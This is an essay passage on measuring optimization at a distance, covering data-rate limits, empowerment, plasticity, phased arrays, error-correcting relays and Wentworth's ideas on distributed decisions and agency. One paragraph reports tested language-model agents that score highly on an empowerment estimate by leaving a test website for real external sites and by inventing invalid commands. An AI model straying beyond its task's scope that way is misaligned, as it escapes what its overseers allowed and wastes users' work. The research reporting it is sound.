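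Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations*, pointed out that physical laws fix what a sensor transmits, so theorems that assume the best possible code don't settle what a given sensor can do. The same group's longer paper, *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026), proves that the minimum rate nevertheless stays the same. Let h(t) be the controller's uncertainty about the unstable modes, in bits, just before the reading at step t, and let I(t) be the new information in that reading. Without disturbances,

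h(t+1) = h(t) + Σ log₂|λᵢ| − I(t).

If the state stays within bounds, h cannot keep rising, so the average of I(t) must be at least Σ log₂|λᵢ|. Disturbances can only add to the uncertainty, so they cannot lower this minimum. The argument holds for any sensor, however distorted or noisy, so the minimum depends on the distant system and not on the code.

It can also be used to rule out sensors. Suppose a sensor's signal always lies between −1 and 1, however far the pole leans, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to it. The readings then have a variance of at most 2, of which the noise contributes 1, so by the bound that Li and colleagues derive, each reading carries at most ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. A system with a = 2 needs 1 bit per step, so no controller can hold it on target with this sensor.

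Having enough information does not guarantee success, even without disturbances. A camera might show how far the pole leans but not in which direction. The controller could then narrow the lean down to two tiny ranges, one on each side. The uncertainty in bits is very small, but the average squared error stays large because the two ranges are far apart. Li and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore adds to the minimum rate a term for how far the controller's beliefs depart from a bell curve. This term is zero for linear sensors with Gaussian noise.

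### Choosing the target and the boundary

A party is a nonlinear system. For such systems, control theorists use invariance entropy, which measures how fast the number of control sequences needed to keep the system inside a target set, from any of its possible initial states, grows over time. If that number doubles with every step, the entropy is one bit per step. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) describes invariance entropy as the smallest data rate above which a controller can keep the system in the set, and *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) extends the idea to systems with unpredictable disturbances. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* states that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it in a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally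 different problems, whereas similar methods handle all three for linear systems.

The amount of information needed can also depend on exactly how the target is defined. Yao (2026), in *Invariance Entropy in the Dust*, constructed a system whose initial state contains an endless list of instructions, each either +1 or −1. The state stays exactly on target only if the control follows the list. Nothing in the system is unstable, and the effect of a wrong choice shrinks exponentially the later it occurs. Staying exactly on target still requires one bit per unit of time, because each new instruction doubles the number of control sequences the controller might need. If the target includes a margin of error, however small, only a finite number of instructions matter and the rate falls to zero. Noise would hide such fine distinctions in most real systems, so the version with a margin is more useful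 for distant steering.

In all these results, an engineer has already chosen the target and decided which part of the world is the controller. The second choice is the less serious problem. The controller learns about the state only through the loop, so at least log₂|a| bits per step must cross any line that separates the system from whatever decides the corrections, whether the line is beside the camera or beside the controller's computer.

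The choice of target is harder to avoid. An observer who sees only that a distant variable is steady can't tell whether anything is steering it. A pole lying on the floor, for example, stays within fixed limits without any flow of information. But if the observer also knows that the variable's deviation would double at every step without correction, they can infer that some controller is receiving at least one bit about the variable per step.

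## Measuring how far an agent's influence reaches

The data-rate theorem concerns the information a controller must receive. Empowerment measures the flow in the opposite direction, from an agent's actions to what it can later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single quantity to capture what things such as sugar near a bacterium, high rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account have in common. All of these seem worth having, and all give their owner more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

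Counting the available actions is not enough, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore treated everything between the agent's actions and its sensor as a channel. If Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and S(t+n) is what the agent senses afterwards, its n-step empowerment is the capacity

Eₙ = max I(Aⁿ; S(t+n)),

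where the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. The agent commits to a whole sequence at the start and can't change it along the way.

### Counting cells on a grid

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) points out. Suppose an agent on an endless grid can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right, and senses its own position. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. The 25 possible two-step sequences end in only 13 different cells, so the two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

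Walls reduce the number of cells an agent can reach. If moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, an agent beside a long straight wall can reach 9 cells in two steps, and one in a corner can reach 6.

Noise lowers empowerment without removing any cells. Suppose that in one step out of five, a gust of wind replaces the chosen move with one of the five moves at random. The chosen move then happens 84 percent of the time and each of the others 4 percent of the time. One-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to

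log₂ 5 − 0.84 log₂(1/0.84) − 0.16 log₂ 25 ≈ 1.37 bits.

This case is easy because the noise affects every move in the same way. In general, finding the best probabilities takes an iterative method, and Klyubin and his co-authors used one by Richard Blahut. It starts with all sequences equally likely. For each sequence, it calculates D, the KL divergence between that sequence's outcomes and the average outcomes, then multiplies the sequence's probability by 2ᴰ and rescales. Repeating this shifts probability toward sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average. The method can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, because mutual information is a concave function of the input probabilities. Tishby and Polani also rely on this property in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*.

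An agent's measured influence depends on its sensor as well as its moves. In one of the 2005 experiments, an agent with the same five moves could sense only which of up to 20 nearby points had the strongest signal from a source. It could reach 41 cells in four steps, so its influence would be 5.36 bits if it could sense its position exactly. Near the source, the best sensor found by evolutionary search gave 4.32 bits (log₂ 20), the most that 20 readings allow. When the agent started 20 cells to the side of the source and 20 cells up, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits, equivalent to seven distinguishable outcomes.

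What the agent knows at the start can also matter, as with the toggle button for the hall lights. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) therefore distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over the possible states of the world, from empowerment that depends on the current state.

### Longer horizons

The table shows the grid agent's empowerment in bits for different horizons and surroundings.

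| Steps | Open grid | Beside a wall | In a corner | Centre of a closed 3 × 3 room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.17 | 2.58 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 5.36 | 4.64 | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 6.92 | 6.04 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 14.30 | 13.32 | 12.33 | 3.17 |

With a horizon of one step, empowerment is the same in the closed room and the open grid. At ten steps, it is 4.6 bits higher in the open grid, because the agent there could by then be far beyond where the room's walls would have stopped it. In this sense empowerment measures reach. A longer horizon takes in more distant opportunities and obstacles, and empowerment stops growing when extending the horizon no longer adds to the agent's options.

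However, a long horizon doesn't guarantee that any single action reaches far. Suppose the planner stands beside a light switch, and a caretaker turns all the lights off at midnight. Nothing the planner does tonight affects tomorrow evening's lights. It still has one bit of empowerment over them, but only because it can press the switch again tomorrow.

To isolate reach, one can fix the period of action and move the reading later:

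max I(Aⁿ; S(t+n+k)),

where the agent does nothing during the last k steps. The 2005 definition allows this, since the sensed state can be any variable downstream of the actions. If S is the complete state of the world, the data-processing inequality ensures that this delayed capacity never rises as k grows. For the light switch it drops to zero at midnight. For a date on a wall calendar it stays constant for as long as the paper lasts.

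### Having options and using them

Empowerment measures "what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does". Someone dozing in an armchair with a phone within reach has high empowerment because they could call hundreds of people, even though they aren't steering anything while they doze.

Capacity does limit steering, in a precise way. A standard theorem about channels states that the capacity C also equals

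C = min over Q of max over a of D(P(S|a)‖Q),

where a is a sequence of actions and Q is any distribution over the sensed states. Whichever reference distribution an observer chooses, therefore, at least one sequence would apply C or more bits of optimization relative to it. If Q describes what happens while the person dozes, they are applying zero bits and could apply at least C.

For one reference, C is also the most optimization that a blind policy can apply. On the two-step grid, this reference makes all 13 cells equally likely. An agent that always walks to the same cell then applies 3.70 bits, the full capacity, and so does an agent that never moves. The idle agent counts as applying no optimization only if the observer compares the outcome with what would have happened anyway.

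The mutual information between actions and outcomes under the agent's actual behaviour is a different measure. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it on-policy empowerment. Other researchers call it *effective* empowerment and call the capacity *potential* empowerment. It can never exceed the capacity. An agent that chooses each of its two moves at random transmits 3.54 bits, slightly below capacity, because five of the 25 sequences end at the starting cell while only one leads to each of the four corners of the reachable region. An agent that always walks to the same cell scores zero, however much steering that involves. A low value may therefore mean that the agent lacks options or that it has settled on one.

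### Influence in both directions

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, paired empowerment with plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Mutual information can't separate these two directions because it is symmetric. They therefore used directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For two sequences in which each Xᵢ comes just before Yᵢ, it is

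I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹),

where Xⁱ means the first i values of X. Each term is the information that the X values so far add about the next Y, beyond what the earlier Y values already reveal.

Abel and colleagues extended this to any two windows of time. Write O for an agent's observations and A for its actions. Then

plasticity = max I(O → A), over a chosen set of environments,

empowerment = max I(A → O), over a chosen set of agents.

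Unlike in the 2005 definition, these agents can react to what they observe along the way. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa, because each one's actions are the other's observations. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

Comparing separate windows, such as this week's actions and next month's observations, can miss lasting influence because each term leaves out whatever earlier observations already revealed. If the planner writes a date on the wall calendar and looks at it every day, next month's observations of it add nothing, even though the effect has lasted all month. The delayed capacity above is a better measure of lasting influence.

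Abel and colleagues' trade-off between empowerment and plasticity applies to a particular agent in a particular environment. Over a window of actions and a window of observations, empowerment measures the information that flows from the actions to the observations, and plasticity measures the flow from the observations to the actions. Their sum can't exceed the most information that the sequence of actions or the sequence of observations could hold, whichever is smaller. For example, ten choices among five moves can hold about 23 bits, and ten observations of a light that is on or off can hold 10, so the sum is at most 10 bits. The proof shows that the two directed flows add up to the mutual information between the windows, given the past, which can't exceed the entropy of either window.

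They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, coin tosses alone control the light, so the mouse can learn from it but not affect it. At the other end, the lever controls the light, and the mouse learns nothing new by watching it. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) found the same pattern in a world with two states and two actions. The policy that maximized plasticity, at about 0.92 bits per step, had zero empowerment because it always took the same action in a given state.

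This result limits steering less than it seems to. For a particular agent, the theorem's "empowerment" means the information that the agent's actual behaviour transmits. A controller that balances a pole by a fixed rule transmits none, since anyone who knows the past readings can calculate its corrections. Yet the controller in the earlier doubling-system example applied about 9 bits of optimization in ten steps. The trade-off restricts how much an agent can react to its surroundings while also adding information of its own, but holding a distant variable on target may require only reacting.

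Plasticity also doesn't require learning. In a second test, Lucas and Precup's agent could enter a room where every action moved it to a random place or one where it could walk freely. To maximize plasticity, it went to the random room. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) recommends reporting plasticity alongside a measure of how much the agent updates itself, to distinguish learning from reaction. Conversely, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because the agent's observations add no new information about its actions. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring how observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs could avoid this problem.

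### Estimates for simulated robots and language models

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) stopped at five steps in a grid with nine moves available at each step, which allows 59,049 sequences, while ten steps would allow about 3.5 billion.

Recent methods replace action sequences with skills, which are numbered ways of behaving that can react to circumstances. A program picks a skill Z at random and runs it, and a neural network tries to infer Z from a state S₊ reached at a random later time. The more accurately the network can infer Z, the higher the mutual information I(Z; S₊). The largest value of I(Z; S₊) over all sets of skills is the empowerment of the starting state.

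In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to perform such skills and another to move to states where many skills are available. They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions and 1,345 numbers in each observation. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without any external reward, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method. It gathered wood, made tools and built shelters when enemies appeared. This fits the idea that empowerment rewards reach, since a tool is useful only for what the agent can do with it later.

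Researchers can also estimate empowerment from recordings of other agents. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator on recorded movements of simulated robots. For a four-legged robot with a ball, estimated empowerment rose as the robot approached the ball and dropped sharply when the robot kicked the ball away. In a maze, it was highest at the junctions and lower in dead ends, and it collapsed at the entrance of a one-way teleporter with a random destination.

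These maps are plausible, but Garg and colleagues could check them only by intuition, because nobody can compute the true values in continuous worlds. The estimates also depend on the method. With 50 skills, no estimate of this kind can exceed log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, however many futures are available. Of the four older estimators they adapted for comparison, one reached its ceiling almost everywhere and another was virtually unbounded.

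For language models, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated effective empowerment,

E[I(aₜ; s₊ | sₜ)],

the information that one action adds about a later state, averaged over the situations that the agent meets. Their method turns text into lists of numbers and trains neural networks to pick out the real future from random alternatives. The networks score each candidate future twice, once from the agent's current observation alone and once from the observation and the action together. The difference between the two scores estimates what the action adds. The agents pursued many different goals, which kept their actions varied. Otherwise, a model that always made the same best move would score zero.

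The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values in two small games where those values are known. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game with movable boxes and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

A later experiment ran four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on websites built for testing. Empowerment correlated strongly with task performance on three of the four types of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Shopping was the exception, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39. The models are also well behind current ones.

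An agent can score high on this measure by influencing later states in ways that don't help with its task. One model scored high on a copy of Reddit partly because 40 percent of its attempts left the site for real external websites. On a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher because they invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

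Song and colleagues also looked for single actions that open up many options. Typing a valid administrator password scored 0.154 bits on average, while typing an invalid one scored −0.112. The true quantity can't be negative, so the estimator is off by at least about a tenth of a bit here.

The typical error in the two small games was between 0.05 and 0.16 bits, which makes influence over long horizons difficult to measure. After ten error-prone copies, the planner's message has a capacity of only 0.008 bits, which an estimator with errors that large couldn't distinguish from zero. Drawing the later state at a random time also mixes near effects with distant ones. With the settings that Garg and colleagues used, half of the draws come from about the first 69 steps and only about 5 percent from beyond 300. An estimate can therefore be high even if none of the agent's effects last 300 steps.

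*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids the problem by using the shortest possible horizon. It measures how unpredictable a person's next piece of text is to a language model, and uses this to estimate an upper bound on the text's influence. Predictable text must have low empowerment by this measure, so an assistant can write it and leave the other choices to the person. But the bound ignores all later effects. For example, a guest's "yes" to an invitation may be entirely predictable and still determine where they spend Saturday evening.

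### Which later variables count

Ji and colleagues' results depended heavily on which variables they counted. In a simulated arena with a four-legged robot and a ball, they first counted all 42 variables, including the angles of the robot's joints. The robot learned to go to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When they counted only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and kicked it in various directions. In Crafter they counted only the agent's inventory, because counting health and hunger would have rewarded the agent for learning skills that worsened its own health.

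In a continuous world without noise, an agent could encode any amount of information in tiny differences of position, so its empowerment would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps empowerment finite by selecting which parts of the future state to count and adding noise to the sensor. When the noise is small, halving it adds about one bit for each dimension the agent controls, so a comparison of two agents in bits must assume the same noise level for both.

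The original definition of empowerment counts only effects the agent can later sense, so it excludes some of the most distant steering, such as a will that takes effect after its author's death. Song and colleagues instead define empowerment over states of the world. Their definition includes such effects, but an observer must choose the states, much as someone must choose the outcome in Wentworth's goal-to-outcome capacity.

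The choice of which outcomes to count can easily affect the measured influence more than anything else. Suppose the grid agent keeps a diary of its moves. After ten steps, its position can hold 7.79 bits about those moves, while the diary holds all 23.2. Requiring the effect to last doesn't exclude the diary, which may survive for years. Likewise, a planner who counts the call log on their own phone will find far more empowerment than one who counts only what happens in the party hall.

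## How many small actions add up to one distant effect

Almost nothing is left of a single message from the party planner by the tenth error-prone copy, but planners seldom rely on one message. They invite each guest separately, send a reminder and ask a friend to mention the date. Wentworth pictured optimization at a distance as a phased array. The optimizer takes many small actions, spread over space and time. Each is too weak to matter far away, but the optimizer sets them so that their effects add up at the target.

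### Antennas in step

Suppose the wave from each of N antennas reaches the target with an amplitude of 1. Its phase φ is the point in its cycle at which it arrives. Power is the square of the total amplitude, which works out as

power = N + Σ cos(φⱼ − φₖ),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different antennas. With 100 antennas there are 9,900 such pairs. If all the waves arrive in step, every cosine is 1, and the target receives 10,000 times the power of one antenna. If the phases are random, the cosines average zero, and the target receives only about 100 times as much. The waves are then like two people singing the same note, an example from the University of Illinois' *Coherent and Incoherent Waves*.

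If signals from 100 antennas reach a target with random phases, the chance that 99 of them all fall within 30 degrees of the hundredth is (1/6)⁹⁹. Arranging the phases that way therefore takes about 256 bits of optimization relative to random phases. The target then receives at least 7,500 times the power it would receive from one antenna.

*Distributed Transmit Beamforming* (Hanna and Cabric, 2021) splits the full gain into two factors of N. One comes from transmitting N times as much power, and the other from the waves arriving in step. The second factor adds no energy, because the target receives more only as other directions receive less. *Interference*, a chapter of The Feynman Lectures on Physics, describes two antennas half a wavelength apart on a north–south line. When the antennas transmit in step, the intensity to the east and west is four times that of one antenna, and the intensity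 to the north and south is zero. Reversing the phase of one antenna turns the beam north and south without moving either antenna.

A radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so 100 antennas transmitting in phase can reach up to 100 times as far as one. With random phases, they reach only about ten times as far.

The waves have to arrive in step, but the antennas can't observe whether they do. In *Distributed Transmit Beamforming using Feedback Control*, Mudumbai, Hespanha and colleagues showed that separate transmitters can achieve this with one bit of feedback per round, without any transmitter having information about its own phase at the receiver or any other transmitter's. In each round, every transmitter shifts its phase by a small random amount. The receiver then broadcasts whether the combined signal was the strongest so far. If it was, all the transmitters keep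 their shifts, and otherwise they all undo them. As long as conditions along the signals' paths change slowly, the phases eventually align, in a number of rounds proportional to the number of transmitters.

Hanna and Cabric, who tested a different method on flying drones, describe how distance makes alignment harder. Transmitters need to combine their signals when the target is too far away for any one of them to reach alone, but at that distance the signals they exchange with the target to align are also weak and noisy. Longer measurements would help, but the drones keep moving, so the measurements soon go out of date.

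### Repetition and correction

Copies of a message can reinforce one another, even though the planner's invitations don't interfere like waves. If someone adds up 100 noisy copies, the message accumulates, while independent errors partly cancel, as waves with random phases do. This is why the average of many copied strings stayed accurate. For a choice between two days, a majority vote is the equivalent of averaging.

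Over ten links with a 10 percent error rate, a single message arrives wrong 45 percent of the time. If every link instead carries three copies, and the person at the end of the link passes on the majority, the error per link is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent,

and the message arrives wrong about 22 percent of the time.

| Copies per link | Error per link | Error after 10 links | Error after 100 links |
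|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 22% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 7.9% | 41% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 21% |

Where the voting happens matters a great deal. If three copies travel the ten links separately and vote only at the end, the majority is wrong 42 percent of the time. Matching the 22 percent would take about 50 separate copies, because each has lost nearly all its information by then.

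With three copies and a vote at each link, 0.24 bits of the planner's choice arrive, compared with 0.008 bits for a single copy. This is consistent with the theorem that steering cannot increase along the way, because voting only slows the loss.

Voting can also preserve a message indefinitely. In the model of *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, each person in a layer hears from three randomly chosen members of the layer before and adopts the majority view. Consider the lead of the correct day, meaning the share of people who have it right minus the share who have it wrong. A link with error probability δ multiplies this lead by 1 − 2δ. A majority vote of three multiplies a small lead by 1.5. A small lead therefore grows if

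1.5 (1 − 2δ) > 1,

which means that δ has to be below 1/6. With an error rate of 10 percent, the share of people who have the right day settles near 94 percent, however many layers follow. The layers need to grow only with the logarithm of the depth, whereas without any voting they would have to grow exponentially. With an error rate of 20 percent, votes of three can't save the message unless the layers grow exponentially, but votes of five can. Von Neumann had found the same threshold of 1/6 for machines in which the voters make the errors and the links are perfect.

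These models assume that the copies travel at the same time. If a link can carry only one bit at a time, repetition causes delay. Ling and Scarlett (2021), in *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying*, kept the delay small by having three relays in four simply pass on each bit as it arrives. Most of the others take the majority of three bits and send the result three times. Every sixteenth relay works with at least nine bits, every sixty-fourth with at least 27, and so on, taking majorities of majorities.

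The proof that this works is short. Suppose a block crosses one stretch of the row with an error probability of at most 1/48. Then the chance that it fails somewhere in four such stretches is at most 4/48 = 1/12. The next level sends three blocks across those four stretches and fails only if at least two blocks are wrong, which has a probability of at most 3 × (1/12)² = 1/48. The longer stretch is therefore as reliable as the shorter one, and the argument repeats at every level. The final error stays below 1/12 for a row of any length, and the total time is proportional to the number of links. Each link must have an error rate of at most 1/48, but noisier links can meet this limit by repeating each bit. With a 10 percent error rate, five repetitions are enough.

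Ling and Scarlett also proved that, over a long row, the message can cross at most (1 − 2p)² links per step on average, where p is the error rate. For p = 0.1 this limit is 0.64, which is also the contraction coefficient of a single link. The best achievable speed was still unknown when *Maxflow-Based Bounds for Low-Rate Information Propagation over Noisy Networks* (2023) appeared.

All of these schemes need something along the path to do the voting. Ling and Scarlett's relays are all given the protocol in advance, but a guest who hears two different dates may believe the latest one. The planner can use error correction that others have built, such as the codes in phone networks, or can try to add some, for instance by asking guests to check the date with each other, though that request also has to get through.

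### Actions that rest on different information

The antennas all send the same signal, but the actions behind a party differ, and each is based on different information. Wentworth discussed this in another 2022 post, on distributed decisions. He had first emphasized how far the target is from the actions, and here he also considered how far the actions are from each other.

His main example is a group of friends who want to watch a particular film in the evening. One checks Netflix while another looks through their parents' DVDs. The second friend finds nothing and, not knowing about the first search, checks Netflix too. A single person who updated one set of beliefs would look there twice only if they forgot the first result. For the group, the repeated search may be sensible if checking takes a minute and getting a reply from the other friend takes ten.

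Wentworth's *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* gives the formal version. Let X be the state of the world. The i-th decision receives only the information fᵢ(X), and a rule Aᵢ turns this information into an action. The system chooses all the rules together to maximize

E[u(A₁(f₁(X)), …, Aₙ(fₙ(X)), X)].

The result is that each decision then maximizes expected utility given its own information. To see why, consider what the rule Aᵢ should do when its input is o. The expectation is a sum over possible worlds, and this part of the rule affects only the worlds in which fᵢ(X) = o. The contribution of those worlds is

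P(fᵢ(X) = o) × E[u | fᵢ(X) = o].

The first factor is positive and doesn't depend on the action, so the best action maximizes the second. Every decision therefore involves Bayesian conditioning, although the information never comes together in one place.

Wentworth started from a system that is Pareto-optimal across possible worlds, meaning that no alternative would do better in one world without doing worse in another. Rather than assume probabilities for these worlds, he used a standard result from economics to derive weights that act as probabilities, though they need not match how often anything happens.

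Two hosts planning a party can act differently from a single agent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that caterer A has hired a good cook. A's dishes are better than caterer B's with the good cook and worse by the same amount without one. Each host orders one dish. A friend tells the first host whether A has the good cook and is right 90 percent of the time, while a neighbour tells the second host and is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the two reports disagree 26 percent of the time. When they disagree, a single agent with both reports would follow the friend for both dishes, but the separate hosts order from different caterers, even though each makes the best choice given their own information.

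The result is a necessary condition, so meeting it does not guarantee a good plan. Suppose the hosts can each announce the party for Saturday or Sunday. Saturday would suit more guests, but the party fails if they announce different days. If both announce Sunday, neither can improve matters by switching alone, so each decision is the best one given the other, even though both choosing Saturday would be better. Wentworth pointed out that such local optima can occur. His proof also assumes that an action affects only the worlds in which the agent has the information it acted on. This assumption can fail if someone predicts what the agent would do in other circumstances and responds to the prediction.

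Decisions that serve one goal also become informative about each other. If an observer considers two days equally likely, an invitation that names one of them carries one bit. A dozen invitations coordinated to name the same day still carry only one bit together, while twelve independent choices would carry twelve. Coordinating actions to produce a distant effect therefore reduces the number of different messages the optimizer can send.

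Wentworth suggested that people making distant decisions in an organization need to share only a small summary. A cashier in New York doesn't need to know the details of a production line in Shenzhen. But if an item costs ten cents more to make, the cashier has to charge about ten cents more, and if the line makes 10,000 fewer items, the shops have to sell 10,000 fewer. He proposed that such quantities, which add up across decisions, are what people call resources. One reader objected that people use up resources, whereas an abstract summary is supposed to last. Wentworth said that he was mostly confused about this too, and that a resource probably has to meet further conditions, such as being under someone's control.

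### Why one decision is not enough

Thomas Kwa, whose *deriving conditional expected utility from pareto efficient* explains the proof, asked why the proof needs several decisions. A poker player planning what to do if an opponent raises already considers only the worlds in which the opponent would raise. The mathematics works for a single decision. Wentworth first answered that an agent with only one piece of information might be unable to imagine worlds that contradict it. Kwa replied that even a single decision has to allow for different possible observations.

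Wentworth's second answer was better. Suppose an agent makes a single decision and maximizes E[u(A, X) | f(X) = o]. One can define

u′(A, o) = E[u(A, X) | f(X) = o]

and describe the same agent as caring only about its observation and its action, with no interest in the world beyond them. This is the dynamic-programming objection again, with observations included. If the agent makes many decisions with different inputs, a goal about the world can explain only some of its possible behaviour. In Kwa's example, someone who always picks the restaurant with the lowest rating may just like bad food. If they pick the highest-rated restaurants on a delivery site and the lowest-rated ones on a review site, they might want good food and terrible service. With enough such choices, no property of the restaurants explains them all.

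Kwa estimated how many decisions would guarantee this by dividing the number of bits in the state of the world by the number each observation reveals. For the whole universe, the result is around 10¹²⁵ decisions, though he thought the number might fall to something like 10¹⁰ if the agent can observe only that many bits.

Far fewer can be enough if the target is simple. Wentworth said he had not constructed an example, but the two hosts provide one. Let g₁ be how much better A's dish is than B's with the good cook, and g₀ how much better it is without, and suppose now that either can have any value. If the first host orders from A after a good report and from B after a bad one, then

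0.9g₁ + 0.1g₀ ≥ 0 ≥ 0.1g₁ + 0.9g₀,

so g₁ is at least g₀. If the second host does the reverse, the same reasoning shows that g₁ is at most g₀. The two are therefore equal, and both must be zero. Each host's behaviour fits some goal about the food, but together they fit only indifference.

The example assumes that a dish's value doesn't depend on who ordered it. If it does, each host can have a separate goal and any behaviour can be explained, as was the case when the distant outcome included a record of what the system had done.

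### Planning backward through a bottleneck

So far, we have assumed that the optimizer knows which actions will work together. Thane Ruthenis, another researcher in the theory of agency, described planning as the mirror image of inference. Someone who reads a news article works backward from the ink to the words, then to the journalist, and then to the events. A planner also works backward from effects to causes, but starts from an event that hasn't happened yet. Food on the table requires a delivery, which requires an order, which requires a phone call that the planner can make. Calculating utilities backward, as in dynamic programming, is one way to plan like this.

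In Ruthenis's account, actions are a bottleneck. The planner may imagine the whole evening in detail but can't impose that picture on the world directly. It has to pass through a few messages, so planning compresses a desired state of the world into actions that would bring it about. Ruthenis compared this to a known method for inference, the information bottleneck. Given an observation O of some hidden cause W, the method looks for a compressed version M that keeps as little information about O as possible without losing any about W:

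minimize I(O; M) subject to I(W; M) = I(W; O).

He proposed adapting it to planning but did not give the corresponding formula. He was unsure whether the whole framework was a real insight or just a useful way of thinking.

The symmetry is not exact. Ruthenis treated a utility function as a target probability distribution that the planner tries to bring about. A commenter pointed out that an agent maximizing expected utility doesn't reproduce this distribution, because it puts as much probability as it can on the best outcome. If the target gives a 75 percent chance of a party on Saturday and 25 percent on Sunday, the agent chooses Saturday every time. Someone inferring the day of a past party from equally strong evidence should still consider both days possible.

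A narrow bottleneck also makes plans fragile. One participant in a related discussion argued that changing a large environment through a few actions relies on snowballing effects, and so on predicting every stage accurately. Suppose the planner messages one friend, who will reliably tell eleven others if she sees the message, but there is a 10 percent chance that she doesn't. On average, 10.8 of the twelve people hear about the party, the same number as if the planner had written to each of them with the same risk. But with one message there is a 10 percent chance that nobody hears, while with twelve the chance that fewer than eight people hear is about 0.4 percent.

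The most serious objection to planning backward is that it may take too much computation. Cryptographers build functions that are easy to calculate forward but impractical to reverse without a secret. Checking one guess at a 50-bit password takes an instant, but trying every possibility at a million per second would take about 36 years. The channel capacities in earlier sections leave out this difficulty because they are defined for a sender who can find the best input, however long the search takes. Ruthenis acknowledged that inverting the world's dynamics can be very hard even when each forward step is easy.

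A commenter replied that the worst case matters less than the typical one. An agent rarely needs an exact inverse, and a rough one may be enough if the agent can watch the results and keep correcting. Even rough inversion fails for some processes, such as well-designed ciphers and chaotic systems over long periods. The commenter thought that people and other animals mostly cope by avoiding situations where they would have to steer such processes. For example, someone who wants a dry party books a hall instead of trying to work out which movements of the air would prevent rain three weeks later.

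## Whether reach marks agents that reshape the wider world

Wentworth introduced distance to explain why a party planner counts as an optimizer and a rock doesn't. Reach may also be what distinguishes the few things, such as people, that change the world far beyond their own bodies from the majority, which leave their surroundings much as they were.

The argument for this has three premises. Every system optimizes something nearby, because one can always describe what it does as a goal about its own actions. Few systems optimize anything far away, because their influence would have to pass through many layers and still push the target toward particular values. Someone far from a system is affected only by the influence that reaches them. Anyone looking for systems that might reshape the wider world can therefore look only for lasting, aimed influence on distant things.

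This would fail as an account of agency if some agents had no reach or if some things with reach were not agents. Commenters on Wentworth's 2022 post suggested possible examples of both.

### Agents with nearby goals

The commenter aysja thought that bacteria seem like agents even though they act locally, since a bacterium swims up a chemical gradient to eat a chemical that already surrounds it. Wentworth answered this objection by treating the bacterium's own future state as its target.

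This reply may make a rock count as an optimizer again. Another commenter, ryan_b, remembered reading about a lecture in which John von Neumann applied evolution to atoms. If success means passing one's information into the future, atoms are excellent at it because most are so stable. By that standard, a rock optimizes for remaining a rock, and it probably does this best by hardly interacting with anything. A rock's shape today certainly predicts its shape in a century, across any number of layers.

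The reference distribution and robustness can separate the bacterium from the rock, but distance alone can't. A bacterium that stopped swimming and repairing itself would soon die, so its behaviour makes a large difference to its own future. A rock has no comparable behaviour to stop. A damaged bacterium can also often repair itself, which a chipped rock can't do. Wentworth's reply therefore depends on robustness as well as distance.

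Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about a few variables very close to itself, and suggested that it would nearly always have to control distant things as a means to its nearby ends. For example, someone who wants only a warm living room for the next ten years needs an income and a supply of fuel. Wentworth gave a different defence. He said that if an agent doesn't care about distant things even as a means, he probably doesn't care about that agent, because it will stay in its "tiny corner of the universe" and hardly affect him.

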